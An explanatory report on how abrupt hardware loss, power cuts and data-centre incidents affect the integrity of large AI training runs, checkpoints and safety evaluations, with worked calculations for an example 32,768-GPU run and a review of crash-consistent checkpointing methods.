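# What abrupt hardware loss does to the integrity of AI training runs and safety checks

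## What a training run keeps in memory and what a lost machine takes with it

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on its parameters, a huge set of adjustable numbers. During training, the developer feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Training the biggest models takes weeks or months on a cluster of thousands of servers, joined by a fast network and filled with GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic. Some of those machines will break down before training ends.

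Engineers usually treat a breakdown as lost time, but it also raises questions of integrity: whether the resulting model is the one the developer set out to train, and whether the developer ran the promised safety tests in full on that model. The answers depend on what was in the memory of the machines that stopped and what the other machines still hold.

The calculations from here on use an invented case, the example run. It has 32,768 GPUs in 4,096 servers, spread evenly over four data halls, and trains a model with one trillion parameters. One cycle of training takes 20 seconds. After every 100 cycles, or about every 33 minutes, the run saves a checkpoint, a copy from which it can restart. These figures are plausible. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports running a two-trillion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs at NVIDIA. *Training LLMs with Fault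 Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes training at Meta with 20-second cycles and a checkpoint every 100 cycles.

### One step

Engineers call one training cycle a step. Each group of GPUs first loads its share of a batch, the text set aside for that step. The GPUs run the text forward through the model's layers to get predictions and an error score, called the loss. Then they work backward through the layers to compute a gradient for every parameter, which is a number that shows how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly.

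Different groups have processed different text and so have different gradients. In the gradient exchange, which engineers call all-reduce, the groups combine their gradients so that they all have the same numbers. In the update, the final stage, a rule called the optimizer uses the combined gradients to change the parameters. The stages overlap somewhat. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an open guide to training on GPU clusters, explains that the exchange for the model's last layers can begin while the GPUs are still computing gradients for the earlier ones.

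The damage from a machine failure depends on when in the training step it happens. Kim, Kim and Kim (2026) point out in *Leto*, a paper on fast recovery, that the parameters do not change while the GPUs compute gradients. A failure then loses only unfinished work, because the other GPUs can discard their partial gradients and restart the step from the same parameters. During the update, however, the GPUs overwrite the old parameters in place, and a failure can leave some parameters one step ahead of the rest. On a model of 6.9 billion parameters, Kim and colleagues measured 12,566 milliseconds of computing and 47 of updating, so the update took about 0.4 percent of the step. The proportion would differ on a bigger cluster, but a two-month run at 20 seconds a step would still include about 260,000 updates.

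### The parts of the training state

Gradients last for one step. The training state is what has to last longer, namely everything that the run needs in order to continue exactly. In the example run it has these parts:

| Part | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, working copy | 2 TB (2 bytes each) | The GPUs compute predictions and gradients with it |
| Parameters, precise copy | 4 TB (4 bytes each) | The optimizer applies its changes here |
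| Running average of each gradient | 4 TB (4 bytes each) | Steadies the direction of the update |
| Running average of each squared gradient | 4 TB (4 bytes each) | Scales the update to the usual size of that gradient |
| Step count and learning-rate schedule | Negligible | Set how far parameters move at this point in the run |
| Random-number state | Negligible | Lets random choices continue in the same sequence |
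| Position in the data | Negligible | Determines which text comes next |

That makes 14 bytes per parameter and 14 terabytes in all. The run keeps two copies of the parameters, one in two-byte numbers and one in four-byte numbers. GPUs work faster with two-byte numbers, but these carry only two or three significant digits, so rounding would erase many small updates. The optimizer therefore updates the four-byte copy, and the GPUs round the result to two bytes for the next step.

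The two running averages make up the optimizer state. They belong to Adam, a widely used optimizer. For each parameter, with gradient g at step t, Adam computes

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

where β₁ and β₂ are constants slightly below 1. Both averages start at zero, so Adam corrects for that by dividing m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ. It then moves the parameter, against the direction of the gradient, by the learning rate times m/√v (a tiny constant prevents division by zero). The step count t is thus part of the arithmetic and more than a label. Suppose that a restart brought back the parameters but set m, v and t to zero. At the next step the corrected m would equal g and the corrected v would equal g², so m/√v would come out at almost exactly plus or minus 1. Practically every parameter would move by the full learning rate, whether its gradient was large or trivial. No error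 message would appear, and the run would have left its course.

The small parts of the saved state matter as much as the large ones. Without a record of its position in the data, for example, a restarted run may repeat some text and skip other text. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes its run's position as the number of documents taken from each source, the number of passes through each source, the state of the random generator that picks the next source, and the leftover text waiting to go into the next training window. *SOLAR* (2026), a method that adjusts the learning rate during training, restores similar information when it returns to an earlier checkpoint, including a separate random-number state for every process.

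Fourteen bytes is one convention among several. *SlideDP* (2026) and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) both count 16 because they include two bytes for the gradient, which a checkpoint taken between steps can leave out. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* counts 10 for a run without the precise copy. Newer methods reduce the total further. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek updates most of its model with Muon, an optimizer that keeps one running average where Adam keeps two. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reduces Adam's 16 bytes to 7 and cuts checkpoint size by more than half.

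With Adam in its usual form, though, the optimizer state makes up most of a checkpoint, as *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) notes. Using or testing the example model requires only the 2-terabyte working copy, while continuing to train it requires all 14 terabytes.

### Replicas, shards and why one failure stops the run

An H100, a common GPU, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 14 terabytes would fill 175 of them and leave no room to compute. Developers therefore divide the work, usually in several ways at once. They can split the training text among several groups of GPUs, each of which holds the whole model. They can split the model by layers, so that each GPU passes its results to the GPUs that hold the next layers. They can also split individual layers, so that each GPU holds part of a large table of numbers and computes part of the answer.

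Network speed largely determines where each kind of split is placed. GPUs that share a layer have to exchange intermediate results at every layer, and Fan and colleagues observe that this is fast only among GPUs on the same very fast local links. Groups split by data need only one exchange per step, so they can be further apart. At Meta, messages between buildings take 30 times as long as messages within a rack, so Salpekar and colleagues keep each full copy of the model inside one building or one network zone within it.

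A replica is a group of GPUs that together hold one full copy of the model. A shard is the part of the training state that one GPU or server holds. The example run has 16 replicas, four in each hall, and each replica has 2,048 GPUs in 256 servers. Each GPU's shard is about 6.8 gigabytes, and each server's is about 55 gigabytes.

How much data a run loses when a server fails depends on how much the replicas duplicate. In the example run, as at Meta, every replica holds all the parameters and optimizer state. If one server fails, the 55 gigabytes it held still exist in 15 other places. If a whole hall fails, the run loses four replicas but still has twelve.

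Many runs save memory by dividing the optimizer state among the replicas, so a hardware failure can destroy the only copy of part of it. *FFTrainer* (2025), another recovery system, assumes that when there are several replicas, the model weights always exist elsewhere, but the optimizer state does so only if the run has not divided it. Frameworks that divide the optimizer state usually divide the high-precision copy of the parameters too. If the example run did this, each replica would hold 0.75 terabytes that no other replica had. Losing a server would destroy about 3 gigabytes of this unique state, and losing a hall would destroy 3 terabytes, a quarter of the total. Unless the run kept spare copies somewhere, it would then have to go back to a checkpoint. Each replica also has its own position in the data, since it works through its own text. Meta's system writes the positions of all GPUs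 into one small file at every step.

Most large runs stop when one GPU stops, even if the full training state is saved in another hall. The replica that lost the GPU is missing part of its layers and cannot compute. The other replicas cannot complete the gradient exchange, which needs a contribution from every replica. Salpekar and colleagues add that the usual communication software needs the full list of members at the start and cannot change it during the run. So the healthy GPUs sit idle until a time limit runs out, and then the whole job restarts. *MoFa* (2025), a study of training performance by the AIH Training Team, also attributes the fragility to this tight synchronisation. Meta built its own system to avoid the problem by taking only the damaged replica out of service.

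### Faults with and without an alarm

In a fail-stop failure, a machine halts and the other machines or the operators notice. A silent fault produces a wrong result without triggering an alarm. Engineers call this silent data corruption (SDC) when faulty hardware is the cause.

According to Kim and colleagues, the error-correcting code in GPU memory repairs a single flipped bit. If two bits flip within one protected block of 32 bytes, the code can detect the damage but not repair it, and the driver blocks access to that stretch of memory. The training process may die as a result, which at least makes the failure visible. But the code protects only stored numbers and does not check whether a circuit multiplied them correctly. At Meta, staff found some corruption only when they evaluated the model, by which time the run had already been training on bad numbers.

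Software can also fail silently. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system Amazon uses to validate training, reports 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models, 32 of them silent. It warns that the loss can keep falling while a run trains the wrong model. A falling loss shows only that the model is fitting the text it receives, which can happen even with the wrong text or the wrong starting numbers.

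An abrupt hardware loss halts the run, which is hard to miss. To restart it, software has to find the right checkpoint, load thousands of shards and hand out the data again. According to Wen and colleagues, a fault in converting or loading checkpoints can make a run resume from a different state and usually raises no error. That makes it a greater danger to the run's integrity than the halt itself.

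### Three tests of integrity

A run that has lost hardware has kept its integrity if it passes three tests.

All parts of the training state must belong to the same step. Parameters from step 5,000 combined with running averages from step 4,900 are inconsistent, even if every file is undamaged. A replica that stopped halfway through an update is also inconsistent.

The run must also continue as a fault-free run could have. Kim and colleagues set a strict version of this as a design goal. Given the same data order, random numbers, starting state and settings, and deterministic execution, the parameters and the loss after every step must match those of a run without the failure. An exact match cannot be guaranteed for most runs, because computers round after each addition, so the order of adding can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right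 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but adding the two small numbers first gives 101. GPUs add in whatever order is quickest, so two healthy runs can drift apart slightly. A recovered run may differ from a fault-free one in this way, but not because it skipped text or reset averages.

In practice, a restored run can match an uninterrupted one very closely. In one *SOLAR* experiment, a deliberate eightfold jump in the learning rate forced a return to a checkpoint. Afterwards the run followed the reference path to within 3 parts in 10 million and used identical training samples. The models had at most about a billion parameters, so the result shows that the saved parts were sufficient there but is weak evidence about a cluster of 32,768 GPUs. *CropCop* (2026), a small plant-disease project whose training sessions had a time limit, gives a plain reason to restore runs this carefully,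 which is that an interrupted session must not silently become "a different experiment".

Finally, engineers need a record of what happened during the run. If they return the example run to step 49,000 and train forward again, there will have been two models called "step 50,000", and a test result filed under that name will apply to only one of them. The two models could both be sound, and only a record of the return would tell them apart. The fullest public example of such a record comes from a small, 1.6-billion-parameter model. Donaghy and colleagues released its data, code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, along with a tool that repeats any single step on ordinary hardware and checks the result bit for bit against the published run. The tool compares hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if any bit of the data changes.

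### Safety checks need the cluster too

A safety check is a test or review of a model's dangerous abilities or behaviour that a developer has said it will carry out. It might test whether the model can break into computer systems or whether it deceives its users. Developers run some checks during training and others before release.

Apart from the human judgement involved, a check of this kind is a computing job. Staff load a copy of the model onto GPUs, give it tasks, let it act in a sealed-off environment and score what it does. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes the computing setup for a non-safety evaluation of AI agents. Each openly available model ran on one to eight GPUs. A scheduling program ran every test condition as a separate cluster job, and up to eight attempts ran at once, each in its own sandbox. With five repeats of every condition, the study recorded 18,240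 attempts.

In this arrangement, somebody will notice if the GPUs that serve the model go down, because every attempt connected to them stops. The loss of a server that hosts a single sandbox is easier to miss, since only one attempt disappears from a very long list.

Wen and colleagues cite a 2020 study of 400 program failures on a Microsoft computing platform, in which failures during model evaluation made up 24 percent of the cases but 81 percent of the GPU time. These failures came from program errors rather than lost machines, and the platform predates today's models, so the figures don't measure how often hardware interrupts a safety check. They do suggest that repeating a failed evaluation may take a lot of GPU time, which gives a developer in a hurry a reason to accept the part that finished.

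## How often machines fail and how much can go at once

Meta's published figures give a good idea of how often a large run stops. On a recurring training job with about 32,000 GPUs, nearly the size of the example run, Salpekar and colleagues recorded an average of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. They sorted 678 interruptions by cause:

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU main memory | 155 | 22.9% |
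| Devices on the PCIe bus, which links the parts of a server | 122 | 18.0% |
| Communication timeouts | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU computation | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Host maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Operating-system kernel faults | 39 | 5.8% |
| System reboots | 38 | 5.6% |
| Invalid numbers and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4.4% |
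| All others, including cooling (2) and unknown (7) | 20 | 2.9% |

Meta attributes 78 percent of these interruptions to hardware. The rows that plainly name a hardware fault, including silent corruption, add up to only 65 percent, so Meta must also have counted some of the ambiguous rows. Timeouts are one such row. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) explain that a timeout means only that one GPU waited several minutes for an exchange that never finished. The network may have failed, or another GPU may have got stuck loading data, so the GPU that raises the error may be working perfectly.

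The mix of causes also changes over time. Faulty GPU computation was Meta's leading cause of failure until engineers fixed specific faults and began aggressively removing malfunctioning GPUs. PCIe devices, which had caused almost no failures before, became the second leading cause.

At a rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, the example run's 4,096 servers would have 9.4 interruptions a day, or about one every two and a half hours. A two-month run would stop about 565 times. If the interruptions came at random, about one day in 12,000 would have none.

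Meta lost only 3 to 5 percent of its GPU time to failures at this scale, or roughly five to eight minutes per interruption. The number of restarts matters more for integrity than the time lost, because each restart is another chance to load the wrong state. If one restart in 1,000 went wrong unnoticed, the example run would have about a 43 percent chance of at least one such error in two months.

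### Two failure rates from the same company

Larger jobs fail more often. With N servers and r failures per server per day, the average time between failures is 24/(N × r) hours. Kokolis and colleagues checked this formula against 11 months of data from two Meta research clusters and found a close match for jobs of up to about 4,000 GPUs, so applying it to larger jobs is extrapolation.

A job with 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 servers. At Meta's rate of 2.3 failures per 1,000 servers per day, it would fail 29 times a day, or once every 50 minutes. But Salpekar and colleagues report one failure every 18 minutes, which implies a rate of 6.4, almost three times what they measured on 32,000 GPUs. They describe the 18 minutes as an estimate from their studies in one place and attribute it to production data in another.

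The older research clusters offer a likely explanation. Kokolis and colleagues measured 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers per day in the larger cluster, which trained language models among other things, and 2.34 in the smaller one, which mostly served vision research. At the higher rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one failure every 17.7 minutes. Neither paper makes this connection, so the explanation is an inference from two matching numbers.

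Other published rates fall in between. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARe*, a proposal for keeping very large runs going through failures, start from the roughly 4 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day that Meta reported for its Llama 3 model. The table applies each rate to both sizes of job:

| Origin of the rate | Failures per 1,000 servers per day | Example run | 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
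| Meta's 32,000-GPU job (Salpekar and colleagues) | 2.3 | every 2.5 hours | every 50 minutes |
| Meta's vision cluster (Kokolis and colleagues) | 2.34 | every 2.5 hours | every 49 minutes |
| Llama 3 (Lee and colleagues) | about 4 | every 1.5 hours | every 29 minutes |
| Meta's general research cluster (Kokolis and colleagues) | 6.50 | every 54 minutes | every 18 minutes |

Lee and colleagues extend their estimate to 600,000 GPUs, where a failure would come every five minutes.

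Meta's discrepancy may have other causes. A job that spans several buildings depends on more network equipment, and new machines may have more faults. Failure rates also vary widely over time. In the general research cluster, the 30-day average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day within a year. At the top of that range, the example run would stop every 20 minutes.

The discrepancy affects how much of a run is spent training. If restarting the whole job takes ten minutes, as Meta found at about 100,000 GPUs, a failure every 18 minutes leaves 44 percent of the time for training, while a failure every 50 minutes leaves 80 percent. Meta uses the 18-minute figure to justify its new recovery method, which would look less urgent if failures came every 50 minutes. A developer planning a run of that size would do better to prepare for the whole range than to rely on either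 figure.

### Why machines fail together

All these rates come from machines that mostly failed one or a few at a time. Whole halls also fail, because the servers in them share power, cooling, network switches and a roof. The rates therefore can't safely be scaled up to a hall, since that would require failures to be independent, meaning that one server's failure doesn't make another's more likely. If they were independent, and each server had a 0.23 percent chance of failing on a given day, the chance of all 1,024 servers in a hall failing on the same day would be 0.0023 to the power of 1,024, which has about 2,700 zeros after the decimal point.

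Assuming that failures are independent is most dangerous when planning spare copies. Suppose each server in the example run keeps a copy of its shard in the memory of one other server, and replacing a failed server takes ten minutes. If failures were independent, the server holding the copy would fail during those ten minutes about once in 18 years of continuous training. But if the two servers share a power feed, a single fault in that feed erases both copies.

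A failure domain is a set of machines that one event can take out together. Smaller domains sit inside larger ones. In the research clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied, a rack holds two servers, and ten racks share a group of switches. In Meta's newer network, one layer of switches serves each rack, a second connects the racks in a zone, a third connects the zones in a building, and further links connect the buildings. A fault high in this structure cuts off everything below it.

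Some failure domains don't depend on location. A firmware bug at Meta put solid-state drives into read-only mode, and a bug like that can affect any server with the same kind of drive, in any hall. Kokolis and colleagues found that a driver bug was the main cause of job failures in one cluster in late 2023. Spreading replicas over four halls doesn't protect against such bugs if all four run the same software on the same parts.

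A hardware failure in one job can also interrupt others through the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines. At Meta, a large job that fails goes back into the queue with high priority and may push smaller jobs off their machines. Kokolis and colleagues describe a 1,024-GPU job that crashed and returned to the queue 35 times, displacing other jobs 548 times. More than 40 percent of the jobs in the general research cluster used a single GPU, for development or for evaluating models. A safety test that ran as a small, low-priority job could therefore lose its machine because of a hardware fault in someone else's training run.

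Training also links machines through their electricity use. When one failure blocks the gradient exchange, tens of thousands of GPUs stop computing together and the site's power draw falls sharply. Meta uses a "power smoother" to prevent such abrupt changes. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues deliberately killed one replica, and the smoother added 45 seconds to the stall. They have since worked out how to avoid this delay.

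### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026 Iranian drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones", which it keeps physically apart so that one accident does not affect them all. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that the zones of a region lie within 100 kilometres of each other.

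According to AWS's public incident log (AWS, 2026), objects struck a data centre in one zone in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time on 1 March and started a fire. The fire department shut off the power, including the generators. About 17 hours later, AWS began investigating problems in a second UAE zone, which had also lost power.

Amazon designs S3, its main storage service, to survive the total loss of one zone, and S3 worked normally until the second zone went down. Customers then saw high failure rates when saving and reading data. Servers in the third zone kept running, but for a time customers could not start new ones anywhere in the region. A training run in the third zone might have continued, but it would have had trouble saving a checkpoint to S3 and could not have replaced a broken server with a new one from the region.

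On 2 March AWS confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that a strike close to a facility in Bahrain had damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. It advised customers to back up their data and consider moving to other regions, and by the next day it was strongly recommending that they move. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* also reports mechanical failures in the cooling systems and further attacks in the following weeks. According to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026), Bahrain lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline.

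AWS's estimate of the repair time grew from several hours on the first day to at least a day on the second, and to several months by the end of April. On 15 September it announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone. Markovic reports that AWS plans its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

Most customers had by then got their services running elsewhere by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach, according to an AWS statement quoted by Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. But the database company MongoDB warned customers in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that databases in Bahrain could no longer be moved, backed up or restored. An operator who believes the first repair estimate and waits may lose the chance to copy the data.

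### The grid event in Virginia and the count of fires

At 07:56 on 22 July 2026, about 3,800 megawatts of demand switched to back-up power after a fault on one 230-kilovolt power line in Virginia. Wharton (2026) described the event in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, presented to a committee of PJM, the organisation that runs the grid in Virginia and neighbouring states. It was the largest event of this type that PJM had seen, following similar ones in July 2024 and February 2025. If each server draws 10 kilowatts, the example run would use about 41 megawatts, so the load that switched over equalled that of more than 90 such runs.

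The load dropped off the grid in two waves, according to *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026). Wharton thinks the likely cause was how data centres respond to a voltage dip. A line fault briefly lowers the voltage over a wide area, and protective equipment inside each data centre may react by disconnecting the site from the grid. In the similar 2024 event, customers' protective equipment, not the utility's, disconnected all of the lost load, according to *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026). Buildings with separate power connections can therefore drop off the grid together because their equipment reacts to the same voltage dip.

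PJM reported large swings in voltage and frequency but no significant effect on the grid's reliability. It is now considering rules that would require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances. None of these accounts mentions servers stopping, so as far as anyone has reported, the data centres switched to back-up power en masse without a mass loss of computers. The event still tested the back-up systems of many buildings at once. If each of the example run's four halls had a 1 percent chance of failing to switch over, such an event would have about a 4 percent chance of taking down at least one hall.

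The number of fires and power failures at data centres has doubled since 2024, according to a DCD trade-press report on data from the Energy Incident Register (*Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024*). The number of data centres has also grown, so the risk to any one hall may have risen much less, or not at all.

None of the accounts of the strikes, the grid event or the fires reports damage to an AI training run. This is only weak evidence that no run was harmed, because cloud companies do not normally disclose what their customers were computing, and developers have little reason to publicise a loss. Without such reports, how suddenly losing a hall would affect a real run has to be inferred from the system's design and from deliberate tests such as Meta's.

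### What each kind of failure takes away

A failed network switch makes servers unreachable but leaves their memory intact as long as the power stays on. A power cut erases GPU memory and ordinary server memory, while files on disk normally survive. Fire, explosions and water can destroy the disks too.

A fault in a cloud company's control software can keep customers from replacing failed machines. On 11 November 2026, customers in one of AWS's Tokyo zones had trouble starting new servers or connecting them to the network for 5 hours and 45 minutes. Servers that were already running kept working unless their owners changed the network settings. A training run would have been unaffected until it needed a replacement server, which at the example run's failure rate would have happened about twice in that time.

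For the example run, the main failure domains look like this:

| What fails | What the run loses | How long it stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| One server | 8 GPUs and the 55 gigabytes of training state in their memory | Up to about five minutes to find a replacement at Meta, less with machines on standby |
| Switches shared by ten racks | Contact with about 20 servers | Until staff repair the fault or redirect the traffic |
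| A cloud zone's control software | The ability to add or replace servers | Nearly six hours in Tokyo |
| Power or cooling for one hall | 1,024 servers, four replicas and everything in their memory | Probably hours, if the equipment is intact |
| Fire, blast or flooding in one hall | The same, and possibly the checkpoints on its disks | Months, or permanently, as in one UAE zone |
| Several sites in one region | Possibly all 16 replicas and every checkpoint stored nearby | Permanently for data held only in Bahrain |

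The last row depends on where the four halls are. Four halls on one campus protect the run against a fire in one of them, but a regional disaster could disable all four. The developer could then continue the run only from a checkpoint stored in another region.

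## Saving the run so that a sudden stop cannot spoil the copy

A failure can also occur while the run is saving a checkpoint. If each save in the example run takes two minutes and one starts every 33 minutes, about 34 of the 565 interruptions in two months will happen during a save.

A sudden stop can leave two kinds of bad copy. A torn checkpoint has files that are missing or cut short, and loading it usually produces an error. A mixed checkpoint has all its files, but some come from a different step. This kind is more dangerous because it may load normally, and the run then continues from a state it was never in.

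### The procedure, stage by stage

The software first copies the training state from a single step out of GPU memory and into the servers' ordinary memory. The best time to do this is while the GPUs are computing gradients, because the state is not changing then. The copy has to finish before the next update begins. In the example run, one replica can copy the large parts of the state for all 16, but every replica has to supply its own random-number state and position in the data.

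The servers then write their shards to storage, in a new folder named after the step. If they overwrote the previous checkpoint's files, a stop halfway through would leave a mixed checkpoint of new and old shards. PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022), a widely used checkpointing library, produces at least one file per process. With one process per GPU, a replica of the example run would write at least 2,048 files.

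The operating system keeps new data in memory before writing it to the drive, so a file the program has written may not be on the drive yet. A flush command, called fsync on Unix systems, makes the program wait until the drive confirms that it has the data. Borrill (2026), in *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake*, gives the usual sequence: write the file under a temporary name, flush it, rename it, and flush the folder. Without the last flush, a power cut can undo the renaming. Borrill also warns that when a flush fails, several Linux file systems mark the data as saved anyway, so a second flush may report success without writing anything. The safe response is to write the shard again as a new file or to abandon the save.

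Next, the software verifies the files. Each server computes a hash of its shard while the shard is still in memory, then reads the file back from storage and checks that its hash matches. A list called the manifest records the name, size, step number and hash of every shard.

When all the shards have passed, one coordinating process writes the commit record, a small file that contains the hash of the manifest. The checkpoint counts as complete only after this record is written, and the software may then delete older checkpoints. It should still keep several in case the newest contains an unnoticed fault.

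| When the power fails | What remains | What a loader should do |
|---|---|---|
| While freezing the copy | Nothing from the new save | Load the previous checkpoint |
| While writing shards | Some of the files, perhaps cut short, and no commit record | Ignore the new folder and load the previous checkpoint |
| While flushing | Files that may have the right names and sizes but missing contents | The same |
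| While verifying | Probably a sound set of shards, but no commit record | The same, unless staff finish the verification first |
| While writing the commit record | A complete record, a damaged one or none | Accept the checkpoint only if the record matches the manifest and every shard matches its hash |
| While deleting an old checkpoint | The new checkpoint and remnants of the old one | Load the new one |

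If a sudden stop interrupts the deletion of an old checkpoint, a loader could treat the remaining files as a complete copy. The software can prevent this by deleting the checkpoint's commit record first.

Jeon (2025), in *Crash-Consistent Checkpointing for AI Training on macOS/APFS*, tested a small version of this procedure on a Mac. Jeon killed the saving program 430 times while it was writing files without flushing them, and none of the new checkpoints was usable. Each crash came before the save was finished, so even the most careful method would have left no complete new checkpoint. Jeon did not run crash tests on the most careful method, and killing a program is a milder test than cutting the power.

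Jeon's test of damaged files is more informative. The checks caught 1,199 of 1,200 deliberately corrupted checkpoints and raised no false alarms on 400 sound ones. In the one they missed, Jeon had overwritten part of a file with zeros, but that part probably contained zeros already, so the hash stayed the same.

### Drives that lose confirmed data

The procedure depends on drives keeping the data they have confirmed. *Evaluating Reliability of SSD-Based I/O Caches in Enterprise Storage Systems* (2019) calls it a "false write acknowledge" when the program receives a confirmation but a power cut has kept the data from reaching the drive.

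In the largest test of real drives, which is now old, Zheng, Tucek and colleagues (2016, *Reliability Analysis of SSDs Under Power Fault*) cut the power to 17 solid-state drives from six makers more than 3,000 times in total. Fourteen of the drives malfunctioned, including some sold as "enterprise-class". One stopped responding altogether after 136 cuts, and another lost access to a third of its storage blocks after only eight.

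Some drives kept later writes but lost earlier ones. This is the worst failure for a checkpoint because the commit record, written last, could survive while a shard written before it disappeared. A loader therefore has to check every hash as well as look for the record. Zheng and colleagues also expected that an interrupted write could damage older data, because in many flash chips one memory cell holds bits from two separate pages. A power cut during a save might therefore also damage the previous checkpoint if it is on the same drive.

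In 2022 Russ Bishop, a programmer at Apple, tried a simpler test. He waited for each drive to confirm a flush and then pulled the cable. According to Neowin's *Your SSD can lose data on power outage even after proper flushing*, two of the first four drives lost data they had confirmed, while four more models tested later all passed. These were ordinary retail drives, whereas many server drives contain capacitors that store enough energy to finish writing when the power fails.

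Neither test gives a failure rate for the drives in today's data centres, but an operator can measure the rate for its own drives. Microsoft's *Flush Test* writes a known pattern to a drive, sends a flush command, cuts the power as soon as the drive confirms, and reads the data back after the restart. Testing is worthwhile even for shared storage, because spreading each file over several drives, as such storage usually does, protects against one bad drive, but a power cut in a hall hits all of its drives at once.

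### How checkpoint software marks a finished save

PyTorch's library uses an index file as its commit record. An early version of the code, hosted on the package site Gemfury, flushed each shard, wrote the index as ".metadata.tmp", flushed it and renamed it ".metadata", a name PyTorch 2.7 still uses. The early version did not flush the folder after renaming the file, so a power cut could make a finished checkpoint look unfinished. This does little harm while the previous checkpoint exists, but could be disastrous if the software has just deleted it.

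When the library saves in the background, it signals once when the copy in server memory is ready and again when the files are saved. The checkpoint would survive a power cut only after the second signal. If a script deletes the old checkpoint at the first signal, the run has no complete copy outside server memory for a few minutes.

Large online storage services need another method, because many of them cannot rename a whole folder in one action. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps checkpoints in several places. Each process uploads its shards and then a small marker. A coordinator checks that all the markers are there and then publishes a file called "_COMMITTED". Recovery ignores any checkpoint without that file.

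The same signal controls deletion. Han and colleagues delete nothing until the new checkpoint is complete in remote storage. Otherwise, a fast server could delete its old shard as soon as its new one was ready, while slower servers were still saving theirs. If the fast server then failed, the servers' memory would no longer hold a complete copy of either checkpoint.

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes saving at a larger scale, in a run on 6,144 GPUs. All the servers in one replica share the work of writing to Amazon's S3. Poolside reports that handling temporary errors and S3's limits on how fast a customer can send requests took a lot of engineering.

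Even a complete checkpoint with correct hashes can contain the wrong numbers. *SCOUT* (2026), which presents a method for locating faulty hardware, points out that a checksum confirms that the stored bytes match the captured ones, but not that the captured ones were right. At Poolside, for example, the checkpoint code silently converted two optimizer constants to a higher precision in one replica, which then drifted slowly away from the others. A hash of the saved file would have matched. Poolside found the problem by comparing the replicas.

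### Are mixed checkpoints the normal outcome?

Borrill (2026), in *Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure*, argues that in large runs an inconsistent checkpoint is the expected result of saving. Suppose a checkpoint has n parts. Each part is saved with probability q, independently of the rest, and otherwise stays at its previous version. The checkpoint is consistent only if all the parts changed or none did, so

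probability of a mixed checkpoint = 1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each part has a 99.99 percent chance of being saved and there are 10,000 parts, all of them are saved only 37 percent of the time. The chance that none are saved is practically zero, so the other 63 percent of checkpoints would be mixed. Borrill estimates that a run training a 70-billion-parameter model has at least 4,000 parts. With 4,000 parts, 33 percent of checkpoints would be mixed. In September 2026 Borrill revised a related paper, *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, and withdrew several of its claims, but kept the claim that a consistent checkpoint becomes less likely as the number of parts grows.

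The formula is correct under its assumptions, but these fit real systems poorly, and the value of q is only an illustration. At Meta's rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a given server has about a 3-in-a-million chance of failing during a two-minute save. At that rate, none of the example run's 4,096 servers would fail during 98.7 percent of saves. Network errors and overloaded storage would lower that figure, but software can try again after them. If each attempt to save a part has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing and the software makes one independent second attempt, all 10,000 parts are saved 99.99 percent of the time.

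Parts also do not fail independently. Borrill says that correlated failures make mixed checkpoints more likely, but for a fixed q they make a complete save more likely. Suppose the 10,000 parts are spread over 1,250 servers, and each server saves either all eight of its parts or none. With q still at 0.9999, the chance of a complete save rises from 37 to 88 percent.

If every save has its own folder, a part that fails to save is missing from the checkpoint. This torn checkpoint is much easier to detect than one in which the failed part stays at its previous version, which happens only when new files overwrite old ones.

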